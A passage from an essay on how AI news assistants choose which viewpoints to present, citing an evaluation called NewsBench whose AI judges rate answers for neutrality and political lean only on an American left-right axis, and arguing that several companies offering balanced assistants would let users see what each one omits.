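Somebody also has to decide which views get a paragraph. The two-sided format leaves out a person who would allow puberty blockers but not surgery, and one who rejects the terms of the debate on religious grounds. *NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI news answers by the company Forum, shows how hard it is to check such choices. Forum accepts that neutrality has no single definition, so it interviewed experts, turned their views into editorial standards, and has AI judges decide whether an answer reaches "approximate neutrality". Its separate test for political lean measures only the American left and right, so an answer biased along another line, such as secular versus religious, can be rated as having no clear lean.

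If one company decided for everyone which views to include, a view it overlooked would be missing from every user's answer, and users might not notice because the answer looked balanced. He and colleagues warn that few companies have the resources to build and run these models, and that whoever configures them could gain disproportionate influence over public debate. If several companies each offered a balanced assistant and made their own decisions about which views to include, people could compare the answers and see what each company had left out, without having to choose an assistant that took their side.
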